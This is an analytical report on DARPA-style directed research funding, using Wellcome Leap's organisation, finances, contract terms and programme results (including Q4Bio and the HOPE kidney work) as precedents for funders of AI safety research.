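# Wellcome Leap and other ARPA-style science philanthropies as precedents for AI safety funding

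## The ARPA model and what a foundation can copy from it

Several private funders pay for science through directed programmes, in which the funder sets a goal and then looks for research teams that can reach it by a certain date. In the more familiar arrangement, scientists propose their own questions and a funder chooses among the proposals. The best-known model for directed programmes comes from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the arm of the US Defense Department that paid for the network from which the internet grew. The agency was originally called ARPA, so people call its approach the ARPA model, and both governments and philanthropists have tried to copy it.

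Much of AI safety, the research on keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, depends on private money, and its donors must decide how tightly to steer the work they fund. Six private funders have made this decision in different ways and are useful precedents. Wellcome Leap is a nonprofit that Wellcome, a British health charity, launched in 2020. The Gates Foundation ran Grand Challenges in Global Health, the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation backs chosen fields of science for fixed periods, and the Simons Foundation pays for collaborations in mathematics and the basic sciences. Speculative Technologies is a small American nonprofit that runs research programmes and trains people to lead them. Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, already funds AI safety.

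Of the six organisations, Wellcome Leap and Speculative Technologies openly copied DARPA. In *Changing the Business of Breakthroughs*, Dugan and Gabriel (2022) explain that Wellcome hired them, two former heads of DARPA, to build an organisation whose goals and timelines would be more like DARPA's than a conventional research funder's. Ben Reinhardt, the founder of Speculative Technologies, had earlier written a long study of why DARPA works, partly to learn whether organisations elsewhere could adapt the model, according to *DARPA Eight Questions* (2020). The Gates Foundation and Schmidt Sciences also work from written goals and calls for proposals, but neither presents itself as a DARPA copy as Leap does. There is no good evidence that the Moore or Simons foundations set out to copy DARPA, and where their programmes resemble it, it is safer to assume they arrived at similar methods independently.

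### How a programme runs

President Eisenhower founded DARPA, originally called ARPA, early in 1958 in response to the Soviet satellite Sputnik. It has no laboratories of its own and spends its money ($3.50 billion in fiscal year 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency*) on outside companies, universities and government labs, which it calls performers. It has about a hundred programme managers, according to Bonvillian's *IARPA*, a chapter on the intelligence agencies' copy of DARPA. These are scientists and engineers who come from a university or a company and usually stay four or five years. Staff badges show the date the holder's term ends, according to DARPA's 2016 account of its own methods.

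A programme starts with an idea that one of these managers wants to pursue, often in the form of a "what if" question. In 2010, for example, a manager named Dan Wattendorf asked what would happen if an injection of mRNA could shrink the usual timeline for making a vaccine. The manager then has to turn the question into a plan. For this DARPA uses a list that George Heilmeier, its director in the mid-1970s, drew up. DARPA's *The Heilmeier Catechism* gives eight questions:

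- What are you trying to do, in words free of jargon?
- How do people do it today, and what are the limits of current practice?
- What is new in your approach, and why should it succeed?
- Who cares?
- What are the risks?
- How much will it cost?
- How long will it take?
- What are the mid-term and final "exams"?

The exams matter most for what follows because they require the manager to say in advance what would count as failure. Managers spend months revising the case for a program before presenting it, but few people have to approve it. Windham's *Some Questions about the DARPA Model* lists two levels of approval above the manager, the office director and the agency director, each with a deputy.

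The agency then issues a public call for proposals, which states the goal and leaves the method to the applicants. In a 2016 call for an experimental spaceplane, it sought a booster that could carry more than 900 pounds to orbit ten times in ten days. A non-expert could tell whether a booster had done that. Even before the agency picks any proposals, they give it a fair idea of where the technical limits lie.

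The ARPA model differs most from ordinary science funding in how it selects projects. At the US National Institutes of Health or the National Science Foundation, other scientists review the proposals, and strong agreement among reviewers helps an application. Dugan and Gabriel reject any process that needs reviewers to reach consensus and rank proposals, because it favours ideas that already have proof behind them. They would judge a proposal by whether it contributes to the programme's stated goal. Outside specialists still advise DARPA, but the agency can overrule them. DARPA gives the example of an engineer who claimed that his new armour would make military vehicles five times better at surviving roadside bombs. The experts called the idea crazy and thought a factor of two was probably the limit. DARPA paid for the work anyway and got a factor of ten. The example shows that overruling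 reviewers can work, but DARPA chose it, and without a count of the times the experts were right, we can't tell how often it does.

A manager rarely funds only one team. Windham explains that several teams may be trying rival approaches to the same problem or building separate parts of one system. IARPA, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, often goes further and runs tournaments in which teams pursue the same target and are ranked on a common set of metrics. IARPA spends about a quarter of its budget on independent testing.

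### Contracts, milestones and the end date

A research grant typically supports a project for an agreed period, and the funder seldom steps in before the period ends. A DARPA-style contract commits the team to specific results by specific dates, known as go/no-go milestones, and continued payment depends on them. Dugan and Gabriel write that the funder and team can agree to try something in year one, continue into years two and three if it works, and part on good terms if it does not. They also argue that this makes selection easier, because a funder that can leave early can be much less sure at the start. That seems right, and it means the features of the model support one another. A funder that dropped peer review but kept unconditional multi-year grants would take on DARPA's risks without DARPA's means of limiting them.

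Whether a funder uses contracts or grants matters less than whether it regularly uses its power to end them. IARPA awards both, and Bonvillian reports that it reviews each programme every six months and typically drops at least one team per phase. DARPA cancelled its ALASA satellite launcher in 2015 after tests showed that the propellant was dangerously volatile. Cheaper commercial launches were also on the way, which weakened the case for continuing.

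There is less agreement on how strictly to enforce milestones. Windham reports that some DARPA directors declined to judge projects by their original targets, which can prove unrealistic, while others required managers to get formal approval before changing one. Strict enforcement can end a project just after it produces an important finding, but targets are a weak test if managers can change them at will.

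DARPA programmes last three to five years. Dugan and Gabriel defend the short span by pointing out that two weeks without progress use up 1% of a three-year programme. If the results are promising, the agency can start a successor programme, as it did with computer networks from the 1960s through the 1980s. A missed goal does not have to count against the manager. DARPA's hypersonic glider failed about nine minutes into both of its test flights, in 2010 and 2011, and the agency named the man in charge its programme manager of the year.

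### Pasteur's quadrant

The ARPA model suits research that seeks new understanding for a practical use. In a 1997 book, the political scientist Donald Stokes sorted research by whether it seeks new understanding and whether it has a use in view. He called research that does both Pasteur's quadrant, after Louis Pasteur, who learned basic biology by studying microbes to solve practical problems. The quadrant excludes curiosity-driven science, which has no use in view, and purely applied work, which needs no new science.

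Dugan and Gabriel say that Leap works only in this quadrant. The ARPA model fits there because the use supplies a goal and a way to test it, while the missing science means nobody can plan the route in advance, so somebody needs the authority to change course. Without a use, it isn't obvious what the final exam should test, which makes it hard to run basic mathematics this way. If the science already exists, an ordinary purchase order is enough. Wellcome Leap also argues for speed because these opportunities are perishable, since "either the problem shifts or the science does."

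### Five features

For the purpose of comparing funders, the model comes down to five features:

- Who holds direction. At DARPA it is one named manager. Elsewhere it may be a committee, a written agenda or the scientists themselves.
- How testable the goal is. A goal passes if someone outside the programme could say, on the last day, whether the programme had met it.
- Whether the funder can stop projects, and whether it ever does.
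- Whether the money has a deadline from the outset.
- Who is waiting for the result. This means a buyer, regulator, company or other user with both a reason and the means to take it up.

A foundation's board can adopt most of this list simply by deciding to. It can appoint a manager, insist on a testable goal, write contracts that can be ended early and fix an end date. In some respects a foundation has an advantage over DARPA, which needed special powers from Congress to hire quickly and to write contracts free of most federal purchasing rules. Those rules do not apply to private foundations. A foundation can also fund teams in any country, and it does not have to defend a failed programme to legislators.

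Good managers are harder to find. Bonvillian points out that DARPA could pick the most promising technologists because the United States already had a large, publicly funded research system full of them. But one DARPA office director estimated that about 30% of new hires turn out to be "amazing", and said nobody can tell beforehand which ones will. An agency with a hundred managers can accept those odds, but a foundation that hired five at the same rate would have about a one in six chance of getting no outstanding ones. The 30% is an off-the-cuff estimate, but having so few managers would be a risk at any plausible figure.

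A foundation's freedom from outside scrutiny also has a drawback. DARPA has no separate evaluation office, and managers and their directors judge programmes as they go. But the Defense Department's inspector general, the White House budget office and Congress all oversee the agency from outside. If a foundation copies DARPA's internal arrangement without any such overseer, programmes are judged largely by the people who designed them. A testable goal is therefore more important for a foundation than for DARPA.

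### HSARPA, a copy that failed

Formal powers are also not enough if the parent organisation will not let the manager use them. In 2002 Congress created the Homeland Security Advanced Research Projects Agency (HSARPA) inside the new Department of Homeland Security. On paper, its founding statute, now part of the U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* title, was generous. It authorised $500 million for fiscal year 2003, allowed DARPA-style hiring on terms of up to five years before any extension, and let the director hold competitions aimed at specific vulnerabilities. Former DARPA managers joined at the outset, and according to The Learning Agency, DARPA veteran Steven Buchsbaum helped lead the launch.

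The same statute made the director report to an under secretary, which was the source of the agency's trouble. Bonvillian writes that the department did not allow HSARPA to be a separate operating unit and placed it within a more traditional budget and policy office. Many of the early staff left in frustration. In a 2022 reply to Dugan and Gabriel, part of *A New Model for Philanthropy?* in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Bonvillian again writes that the department's overseers limited the agency's freedom of action. An under secretary tried to re-establish HSARPA between 2009 and 2013, but the first Trump administration then moved away from it.

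DARPA's director takes broad priorities from the Secretary of Defense, but *The DARPA Model* describes an agency that decides for itself how to do the research and can act without checking with outside committees. IARPA started work in 2007 and got its first director, a former DARPA manager, in 2008. It kept the power to run and cut its own programmes, and it has lasted.

HSARPA had users, and DHS's web page *Homeland Security Advanced Research Projects Agency*, from the agency's later years, lists the Coast Guard, the Secret Service and the airport security agency among them. But HSARPA lacked control over its own direction, and having users did not make up for that. The case against DHS rests on one informed observer, Bonvillian, who did not try to evaluate HSARPA's work. The warning still applies to philanthropy, since a foundation's board or president can take control away from a programme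 manager just as a department can.

### The buyer

A foundation cannot simply adopt the last feature on the list, because DARPA sits inside a department that buys equipment. In what Bonvillian calls an extended pipeline, the Defense Department pays for the research, then for prototypes, demonstrations and testing, and often buys the first products. Most government science funders stop after the research and rely on industry to do the rest. Many promising results are abandoned in between, in what innovation scholars call the valley of death.

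Having a user lined up also improves the work while it is under way. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, a DARPA manager, Jeff Rogers, was developing a sensor to record the pressure waves that injure soldiers' brains in explosions. When he described it to Special Forces personnel at Fort Bragg, they told him they would never wear it, then discussed with him what they would wear. US forces soon had 10,000 of the redesigned sensors in the field. IARPA involves its customers, the intelligence agencies, even earlier, when a manager first pitches a programme, and again when it reviews proposals and progress. By its director's count, 70% of programmes past their midpoint had handed at least one technology to an intelligence agency, though a single handover is a low bar and the figure is self-reported.

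Having the military as a buyer explains only part of what DARPA achieved. J.C.R. Licklider, who ran its computing work in the 1960s, built a network of research groups whose ideas led to personal computing and the internet. *The Once and Future DARPA* (Bonvillian, 2007) stresses that the agency also deliberately seeded the civilian economy. Companies took up much of that work because they could sell it. Where there is neither a commercial market nor a military buyer, something else has to provide the demand. In another reply in Issues in Science and Technology, a former senior executive at Google and Sun Microsystems suggests that newer ARPAs use what economists call demand pull, in which a buyer's commitment gives others a reason to finish the work. He cites the US government's promise during the Covid-19 pandemic to buy hundreds of millions of vaccine doses.

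Few foundations could make a promise on that scale, so they have to find someone early who can. Matt Hepburn, a manager in DARPA's biology office, said moving a technology into military or commercial use can take as long as five or ten years, which is longer than the programmes themselves.

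## How Wellcome Leap is organised and funded

The Wellcome Trust wanted a funder that could take risks the rest of the Trust would not. In 2018 it announced a Leap Fund for ideas too bold for conventional life-science funding and committed $300 million to it, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Why One of the Largest Health Funders Launched a Spinoff Research Organization*. Regina Dugan, who now runs Leap, told the outlet that people find it very hard to challenge a consensus from inside the organisation that holds it, and she thought companies and governments had the same trouble. The Trust therefore set up Leap, which is modelled on DARPA, as a separate organisation.

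The Trust took about two years to find someone to run the fund. In February 2020 its governors approved Dugan, who had run advanced research groups at Google and Facebook after leaving DARPA. They also agreed to move the fund to the United States and create a nonprofit for it there, according to 360Giving's *Wellcome Leap Inc*, an entry in a public grants database. A grant of £782,901 paid for the set-up. The governors held back the main grant until they had approved Dugan's strategy and business plan. In May Wellcome Leap (2020) announced Dugan as chief executive and Jay Flatley, a former head of the gene-sequencing company Illumina, as chair. Gabriel became chief operating officer.

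Leap has its own board and its own staff, but the Trust owns it outright.

### The Trust's awards

The Trust's main grant entry for Leap in 360Giving runs from October 2020 to September 2030. The description gives the award as $306.9 million for Leap's first ten years, but the listed amount is 498,240,718.27, with no currency sign.

The listed amount is in pounds and combines two awards. An earlier version of the 360Giving data listed three grants to Leap, totalling £499,023,619. The largest was £250,000,000 and the smallest was the set-up grant, which leaves £248,240,718 for the third. At about $1.24 to the pound, that is the $306.9 million in the description. The current entry is exactly £250 million higher than that third grant, so the Trust appears to have added a later award to the original entry and left the old description in place.

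The later award is almost certainly the $335 million that Leap announced in February 2022 (Wellcome Leap, 2022). The two sums match at $1.34 to the pound, and Leap's tax return for the year to September 2022 shows contributions of $333.2 million. Jeremy Farrar, then the Trust's director, said at the time that he expected about 5% of its future funding to go to Leap. The Trust planned to spend £16 billion over the following decade, so 5% would be £800 million.

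In June 2024 the Trust awarded Leap another £465.8 million, to run from November 2024 to November 2030 (360Giving, *Wellcome Leap Inc. Additional Funding to Main Award*). DevelopmentAid's *Top grantees and funding priorities of the Wellcome Trust* lists this as one of only three Trust grants above £100 million in 2024 and 2025. It brings the Trust's awards to Leap to about £965 million. Of that, £716 million dates from 2022 or later, which is roughly what Farrar's 5% implied.

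### What Leap spends

Leap files a Form 990-PF, the yearly tax return that American private foundations must make public. ProPublica's *Wellcome Leap Inc*, a page on the American newsroom's database of nonprofit tax returns, reproduces the main figures from each one:

| Year to September | Contributions recorded | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $307.1M | $1.3M | $305.8M |
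| 2021 | $0.5M | $14.4M | $291.9M |
| 2022 | $333.2M | $87.2M | $550.9M |
| 2023 | $2.4M | $158.6M | $395.3M |
| 2024 | $0 | $155.8M | $238.5M |

Leap took two years to reach its current level of spending, a little over $150 million a year. That is roughly the combined budget of three programmes, as most have budgets of about $50 million. Officers' pay, including $790,408 for Dugan, was about 1% of expenses in 2024. The staff is small, and Inside Philanthropy counted ten employees in early 2022.

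The Trust described its first award as covering ten years. At the 2024 rate of spending, that award and the 2022 one together would have run out in the first half of 2026. Leap therefore needed the 2024 award even to keep running at its existing size.

Leap may not have held much of this money as cash. In the 2024 financial year it had total assets of about $250 million but earned only about $0.6 million in dividends and no interest. The most likely explanation is that most of the assets were promises from the Trust to pay as Leap needed the money. If so, the Trust still controlled the cash, though it had committed the money years ahead.

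The Trust also expected Leap to attract other funders in time. Judging by its tax returns, little outside money had reached Leap's accounts by September 2024, although the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, jointly funds Leap's RNA programme. Then, in September 2025, Leap and Pivotal, a group of organisations founded by Melinda French Gates, committed $100 million to women's health research. In October 2026 the Gates Foundation and Leap each put $50 million into the first three years of a programme to prevent stillbirths, according to Wellcome Leap's *UZIMA* (2026).

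### The master funding agreement

Dugan and Gabriel saw contracts as the biggest obstacle to a fast start. A research funding agreement can take up to a year to finalise, and when several institutions collaborate, work often cannot begin until all of them have signed. Leap therefore settles the general terms with each institution before there is a specific project to negotiate. Universities sign a Master Academic Research Funding Agreement, and companies sign a commercial version.

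When Leap picks a team whose institution has already signed, the two sides only need to agree on a statement of work and a price. Signing does not guarantee funding or give an institution an advantage in selection. If Leap picks a team from outside the network, it asks the team's institution to sign first, and by the summer of 2022 every such institution had agreed.

Wellcome Leap sets out the main terms on its website:

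- Leap gives the performer its share of any joint invention. It keeps a non-exclusive licence for research and development, which it can pass on only to other nonprofits.
- Performers must show Leap a paper or talk before they make it public. Leap has 30 days to check it for confidential or patentable material, and can ask for up to 30 more while someone files a patent application.
- If Leap thinks a performer is making too little effort to commercialise a result, it can ask for a plan. If nothing has improved six months later, it can take over the job itself or give it to someone else.
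- Leap pays full direct costs and the overhead rates that governments have certified, which many foundations refuse to do.
- Leap can end a project "for convenience", meaning without having to show that the performer did anything wrong. A performer cannot. Either side can end one with 30 days' notice if the research turns out not to be feasible.

The third term deals with the adoption gap, the gap between showing a result within a programme and using it routinely. It lets Leap take a result away from a university that is not developing it, a right few science funders reserve. Leap calls this an extraordinary remedy and does not expect to use it. Even if Leap never does, the right gives it a reason to ask what a university is doing with an invention after the project has ended.

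The last term is deliberately one-sided because teams in a programme depend on one another's work, and Leap does not want one of them to leave halfway through. Leap also says it would not normally use its own right to end a project for convenience. The yearly decision on whether to continue a project matters more.

### Under 100 days

When Leap announces a programme, research teams have 30 days to submit an abstract. Leap replies within two weeks with feedback and advice on whether to submit a full proposal. Teams then have another 30 days to write one, and Leap decides 30 days after that. Dugan and Gabriel say it takes under 100 days to get from announcement to the start of work. The steps add up to 104 days if each takes its full time, so at least one has to finish early. Either figure is far shorter than the year or more that they say other funders can take.

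Leap announced its first programme about eight months after it began operating, and received 164 abstracts from 21 countries. It can assess that many quickly because it doesn't convene reviewers to rank them.

Dugan and Gabriel argue that this way of choosing also brings in more early-career researchers and a wider mix of institutions, but they give no numbers. The thirty-day deadline could have the opposite effect, because it leaves little time to assemble a new international team and so may favour groups that already know each other or had heard that a programme was coming.

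Pamela Bjorkman, a biologist at Caltech, estimated that Leap's support had cut one stage of her work on a coronavirus vaccine from two years to six months. The money came from a separate "seedling" budget for single projects that might grow into programmes. This is one grantee's estimate, in a press release from her funder, and the support included help with collaborations as well as quick money. It is still better evidence of faster research than the 100-day figure, which only measures how long Leap takes to start.

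### The network

The institutions that have signed make up Leap's Health Breakthrough Network. Leap named the first 21 in January 2021, among them MIT, Caltech, the Francis Crick Institute in London and the universities of Cape Town, São Paulo and Auckland (Wellcome Leap, 2021). The network had more than 80 members by the summer of 2022 and passed 160 in September 2025. Wellcome Leap now reports over 170 organisations on six continents.

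Leap also says that the network represents more than 1.5 million researchers, but this counts the people who work at the member institutions, nearly all of whom have never received money from Leap. The number of institutions is more informative, because lawyers at each one have accepted the same terms. It shows that universities and companies will sign a standard contract before any project is planned if the terms are good enough. The Trust's money and reputation must have helped, and a smaller funder might find fewer institutions willing to sign.

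### Who can overrule a programme director

Leap's public material describes no equivalent of the office directors who supervise DARPA's programme managers. Its leadership page describes the programme director as adjusting the work and directing the teams. Dugan and Gabriel likewise leave decisions to the manager so that a group cannot weaken them, and they mention no one who could reverse the manager's decisions.

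Leap's chief executive can presumably override a director, because performers sign their contracts with Leap and Leap holds the right to end a project. With ten employees, Leap hardly has room for another layer of management between the chief executive and the directors.

Leap tells candidates not to come for a career, though Holly Baines has led one programme on early childhood and gone on to a second. The leadership page lists sixteen current and past programme directors. It may be incomplete, since Leap's 2022 tax return includes a programme director, Elica Kyoseva, who is not on it. Even if only about 30% of directors are outstanding, which is DARPA's rough hit rate, Leap has very likely found several.

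The board oversees the chief executive, and its members have close ties to the Trust. Farrar and Mike Ferguson, then deputy chair of the Trust's governors, were directors from the beginning. In July 2026 three of the seven directors serving alongside Dugan were senior figures at the Trust. John-Arne Røttingen became the Trust's chief executive in 2024. Fiona Powrie, an immunologist, has been deputy chair of its governors since 2022, according to a biography from the drug company UCB (2025). Richard Gillingwater, whom Wellcome's *Board of Governors* lists as a governor since 2019, had replaced Flatley as Leap's chair by September 2026. Most of the other directors come from business, including Suzanne Nora Johnson, a former vice chairman of Goldman Sachs, and John Young, who spent 35 years at Pfizer.

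Leap does not appear to publish the board's remit or minutes, so it is unclear whether directors approve individual programmes or only the budget and strategy. When Leap applied for the 2024 award, its directors pressed for funding over five years. They argued that steady funding would let Leap build up enough senior talent to plan for succession, which the application describes as one of its key risks. Dugan has been in charge since the beginning, and Gabriel had left in July 2023. The board was right to worry, because the model depends on a few people with DARPA experience and Gabriel's departure left Leap with one fewer in its leadership.

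The Trust thus has at least as much formal power over Leap as the Department of Homeland Security had over HSARPA. It owns the organisation, supplies nearly all the money and has its own people on the board. Nothing public suggests that it has used this power to interfere with a programme. Leap also has protection that HSARPA lacked, since the Trust has made awards that run for years and has said publicly that it wants Leap to work differently from the rest of the charity. A future board of governors could decide otherwise, though.

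### What outsiders can check

Leap publishes the goals and budgets of its programmes. Its home page lists completed programmes with their budgets and the "what if" questions they began with, but not whether they met their goals. Its press releases sometimes report outcomes. In April 2026 Leap announced the results of a $50 million programme on quantum computing for health, which had offered up to $10 million in prizes. One team won $2 million. Leap also described a $5 million grand prize in the release but named no winner, leaving readers to infer that nobody won it.

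Leap does not appear to have published how many projects it has stopped, or why. This is the most important gap, because Leap's case for quick selection depends on dropping weak teams after the first year, and outsiders cannot tell whether it does. Leap could show this by publishing a yearly count of projects started, continued and ended, without naming any team.

The Trust's open data does not break down Leap's funding by programme or team either. For an ordinary university grant, the database gives the university's name, the amount and the purpose, but its entries for Leap record hundreds of millions of pounds going to a single organisation.

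In its application for the 2024 award, quoted in the same record, Leap claims to have met or exceeded all its goals in three years instead of five. The goals seem to come from its 2020 strategic plan, and the entry doesn't list them. The Trust presumably saw the plan before it awarded £466 million, but the public has only Leap's own claim that it met them.

No independent evaluation of Leap appears to be public, and there is little published criticism of it. Most outside coverage reports its announcements. Inside Philanthropy wrote in 2022 that nobody yet knew whether Leap would produce advances better or faster than other funders. The scientists best placed to judge Leap's work may be reluctant to question it, because they often work at institutions that have signed its agreement and some will hope for its funding.

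The Trust has at least set out how it will judge Leap itself. It expects some programmes to miss their goals and will count Leap a success if it has produced "a small number of breakthroughs" by 2030. These should change practice in a field, transform how people deal with a health problem or open up new research. The Trust also wants the breakthroughs to come within five to ten years instead of twenty, and wants others to fund, develop or commercialise them further.

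Leap's programmes have to meet a stricter standard than Leap itself does. Their goals are numerical, such as halving the rate of stillbirths, while the Trust has not said how many breakthroughs it wants or who will decide what counts as one. Nor can anyone observe how long a breakthrough would have taken without Leap. The easiest test to check is whether others have picked up the results, such as by funding further work, but further funding is a proxy for better health, and Leap's own partnerships could help to meet this test.

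## What Wellcome Leap's programmes have delivered

Wellcome Leap has finished six programmes, with combined budgets of $300 million. In its own summary of Leap's first four years, the Wellcome Trust credits Leap with building a research network, speeding up contracts and launching ten programmes. A funder could do all of that without improving anyone's health, so the programmes have to be judged on what their teams found.

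Outsiders can check the results of some of the six programmes much better than others. Q4Bio, on quantum computing for health, ended with a public prize announcement, and one of the finalists has since published details that Leap left out. For HOPE, on engineered human organs, there is a related peer-reviewed study, *Systematic production of human kidney organoids for transplantation in porcine kidneys*, in which Garreta, Moya-Rull and colleagues (2025) put human kidney tissue into pig kidneys. Leap probably paid for some of the work that led up to it. For 1kD (early childhood), Multi-Channel Psych (depression) and SAVE (surgical training), the evidence is Leap's own description, in *emerging breakthroughs*, of products that its teams showed in San Francisco in January 2026. Delta Tissue, on predicting the course of disease, had no team at that event.

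| Programme | Stated goal | Budget | Years | Documented findings | Distance from the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOPE | Bioengineer a kidney that ends dialysis | $50M | One kidney project ran 2021–2024 | Human kidney tissue survived 48 hours in pig kidneys (peer-reviewed, link to Leap's money unconfirmed) | Far: the pig study did not show that the tissue filters blood |
| 1kD | Find a better approach to a child's first three years | $45M | Ended by 2026 | Leap's claim only: a gut product for infants, in development | Unclear: the goal has no measure |
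| Multi-Channel Psych | Double the number of people whose first depression treatment works | $50M | Ended by 2026 | Leap's claim only: software that predicts the best treatment | Unknown without a trial |
| Delta Tissue | Predict how a person's disease will progress | $55M | Ended by 2026 | None in Leap's showcase | Unknown |
| SAVE | Shorten surgical training and open it to people who are not doctors | $50M | Ended by 2026 | Leap's claim only: a training simulator and a low-cost surgical kit | Unknown without a trial |
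| Q4Bio | Develop algorithms that give quantum computers an advantage in health | $50M, including up to $10M in prizes | 2023–2026 | One team met the $2M standard | Missed: no team won the grand prize |

Teams in the less documented programmes may have published papers or run trials that Leap did not mention at its showcase, so the thin record is not evidence that they found nothing.

### Q4Bio

Outsiders can judge Q4Bio, short for Quantum for Bio, more easily than Leap's other programmes because Leap set numerical targets before any team started. A quantum computer calculates with qubits, which can hold a blend of 0 and 1, while an ordinary bit holds only one or the other. A quantum computer is limited by how many qubits it has and by its depth, which is roughly how many operations it can run in sequence before errors spoil the result. It has an advantage on a task when it beats the best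 conventional computer.

Wellcome Leap's call for proposals, *Quantum for Bio (Q4Bio)* (2023), counted more than 40 small experiments with quantum computing in health, none of them substantially faster than conventional supercomputers on a problem of industrial size. Leap wanted algorithms for the machines it expected within three to five years, with 100 to 200 qubits and a circuit depth of 100,000 to 10 million. Depth is the harder limit, as one of Leap's examples shows. A known quantum search method could assemble a human genome with about 133 qubits, but it would need a depth at least ten million times greater than the target allows.

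The programme ran for 30 months in three phases:

- For the first twelve months, teams designed algorithms to fit the target machine, with up to $1.5 million each.
- For the next six, they simulated the algorithms on conventional supercomputers at a scale of 30 to 40 qubits and compared the results with the standard method. Each could spend up to $750,000.
- In the last twelve, they ran the algorithms on real quantum computers, with up to $2 million each.

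Each team needed Leap's approval to move to the next phase. Twelve teams started, according to IBM, whose machines five of the finalists used. Six reached the last phase, led by Algorithmiq, Infleqtion, Harvard, Stanford, Nottingham and Oxford. Public figures on how many teams leave a Leap programme are rare, and Leap has not said how many of these it dropped and how many withdrew. A team that left after the first year had received at most $1.5 million of a possible $4.25 million. Even so, Leap could spend up to $18 million on the first phase, nearly half of the $40 million research budget, before it had to decide which teams to keep.

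Leap offered up to $10 million more in prizes. A team could win $2 million by running its application on a quantum computer with more than 50 qubits, at a circuit depth of 1,000 to 10,000, and showing a clear path to larger machines. Anyone with access to the records could check the qubit count and depth, but Leap planned to use its own technical staff and at least four outside experts to judge whether the path was clear.

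In 2023 Leap promised a single $5 million grand prize to a team that ran its algorithm within the full target range. When the results came out, Wellcome Leap (2026) described the prize as one for showing quantum advantage over the best conventional methods. These are different tests, since a team could run a calculation of the required size and still be slower than an ordinary computer. The change made no difference because nobody won, but it could have decided a close contest.

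On 16 April 2026 Leap announced that Algorithmiq, a quantum software company, had won $2 million. Its team included IBM and the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group. The team calculated how a light-activated cancer drug behaves after absorbing light. Algorithmiq (2026) reports that the calculation used up to 100 qubits, that the drug is already in mid-stage clinical trials, and that no other team won a prize.

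The University of Oxford's *Sergii Strelchuk contributes to world first in quantum computing and genomics* confirms that no team received the grand prize, and explains that the threshold is beyond current systems. Oxford led one of the losing teams, so it was well placed to know the outcome but has some interest in blaming the hardware. Leap therefore paid out $2 million of a possible $10 million.

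The hardware explanation is probably right. Fred Chong, chief scientist for quantum software at Infleqtion, told IBM that IBM's Heron processors were the only available machines that could meet even the criteria for the smaller prize. The grand prize needed at least ten times the circuit depth. Leap had expected suitable machines between 2026 and 2028, but it judged the teams in the spring of 2026, at the start of that period. The miss is therefore better evidence about the pace of hardware than about the quality of the algorithms. Leap could have left the grand prize open until 2028, the end of its forecast period, at little extra cost.

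Some of the losing finalists also produced results. The Oxford team encoded the genome of the hepatitis D virus, about 1,700 bases long, in 117 qubits, and Oxford says nobody had loaded a complete genome onto a quantum computer before. Leap wrote in its 2023 call that 33 qubits could in principle store the entire human genome, which is nearly two million times longer. By the same arithmetic, the virus should need only 12. The team needed about ten times as many because it had to encode the data in a form that a real machine could prepare and measure. Oxford says the team has also tried sequence alignment and two other kinds of genome analysis on real hardware.

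The claims from the other finalists are harder to assess. Chong says Infleqtion's project has "already identified novel cancer biomarkers for clinical evaluation", and that combining quantum and conventional computing could improve on conventional computing alone. A Stanford-led team modelled the chemical reactions that power cells, and Nottingham's team worked on a drug for a form of muscular dystrophy. These accounts come from IBM, which sells the computers, and from researchers describing their own work. An outside group would need to repeat each calculation with the best conventional method before anyone could say what the quantum computer had added.

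Shihan Sajeed, who directed the programme, says Leap now understands much better where quantum computing can create value in health and where it cannot. Knowing where it cannot would be more useful to other funders, because it would help them decide what to stop funding, but Leap's announcement did not list the uses that teams had ruled out. Leap did report that some teams had improved the conventional methods they were competing against, which makes quantum advantage harder to reach but helps anyone who needs the calculation today. Leap expects to launch a follow-on programme.

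### HOPE

HOPE (Human Organs, Physiology and Engineering) has had several versions of its kidney goal. On its home page, Leap wanted a bioengineered kidney good enough "to eliminate dialysis". On the programme's own page, *HOPE*, Leap more cautiously aimed to demonstrate "the advances necessary" to double the five-year survival of patients with end-stage kidney disease, and to "point to" a transplantable kidney within ten years. Trestle Biotherapeutics, a San Diego company that joined the programme, described the aim as tissue that could take patients off dialysis, with whole organs to follow eventually.

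Patients and their doctors would know whether a kidney had ended dialysis. The more carefully worded version is much harder to test, because five-year survival takes five years to measure and the one HOPE kidney project with public dates lasted three. So someone has to judge whether the advances shown so far are the "necessary" ones, and Leap has not said who.

HOPE's second goal was to double the predictive value of the tests that drugs go through before human trials, by building a laboratory platform of several linked human tissues that reproduces human immune responses. Leap says 90% of treatments that succeed in animals fail in people. By that figure, a good result in animals predicts success in people about one time in ten, and doubling that would mean about one in five. Leap could test such a platform on drugs whose results in people are already known, to see how often it predicted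 them.

The pig study is relevant to the kidney goal. The team worked with organoids, small clusters of lab-grown cells that reproduce some of the structure of an organ. They steered human stem cells towards becoming kidney cells and let them clump together. Clumps of 500 cells developed more kidney-like tissue than clumps of 100,000 or more, so the team made the smaller clumps in plates with 1,200 tiny wells in each compartment. After 16 days the organoids contained early versions of the kidney's filters and tubules.

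The team then removed kidneys from pigs and connected them to a machine that pumps warm, oxygenated fluid through them to keep them working. They injected organoids into the artery that feeds the kidney and later returned each kidney to the pig it came from. The researchers examined three of the six treated kidneys after 24 hours and the other three after 48. One more kidney went through the machine without organoids. Human cells were still present in the outer part of the kidney at both times, and blood flow stayed steady while the kidneys were on the machine. Some tubules showed signs of injury.

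Garreta and colleagues also report no major immune response, but the study was too small to show this convincingly. They compared four transplanted pigs with five others, and a difference between groups that small is statistically significant only if the groups barely overlap. They also tested whether immune measures changed over time within each group. With four animals, that test cannot produce a p-value below 0.125, so it could not have reached the usual 0.05 threshold. Rejection can also take longer than two days to appear.

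Science Media Centre Spain's *For the first time, pig kidneys modified with human renal organoids* gives the views of two outside specialists. Iván Fernández Vega, a pathologist at the University of Oviedo who has collaborated with some of the authors, called the study rigorous but warned that there is no evidence yet that the organoids can help with repair or connect to the vessels they would need to filter blood. The pigs' kidneys had no known disease, so there was nothing to repair. Rafael Matesanz, who founded Spain's national transplant organisation, thought the method for making organoids in quantity was probably the most valuable part. He considers organoids usable for drug testing but not yet for transplantation, because nobody has managed to give them adequate blood vessels.

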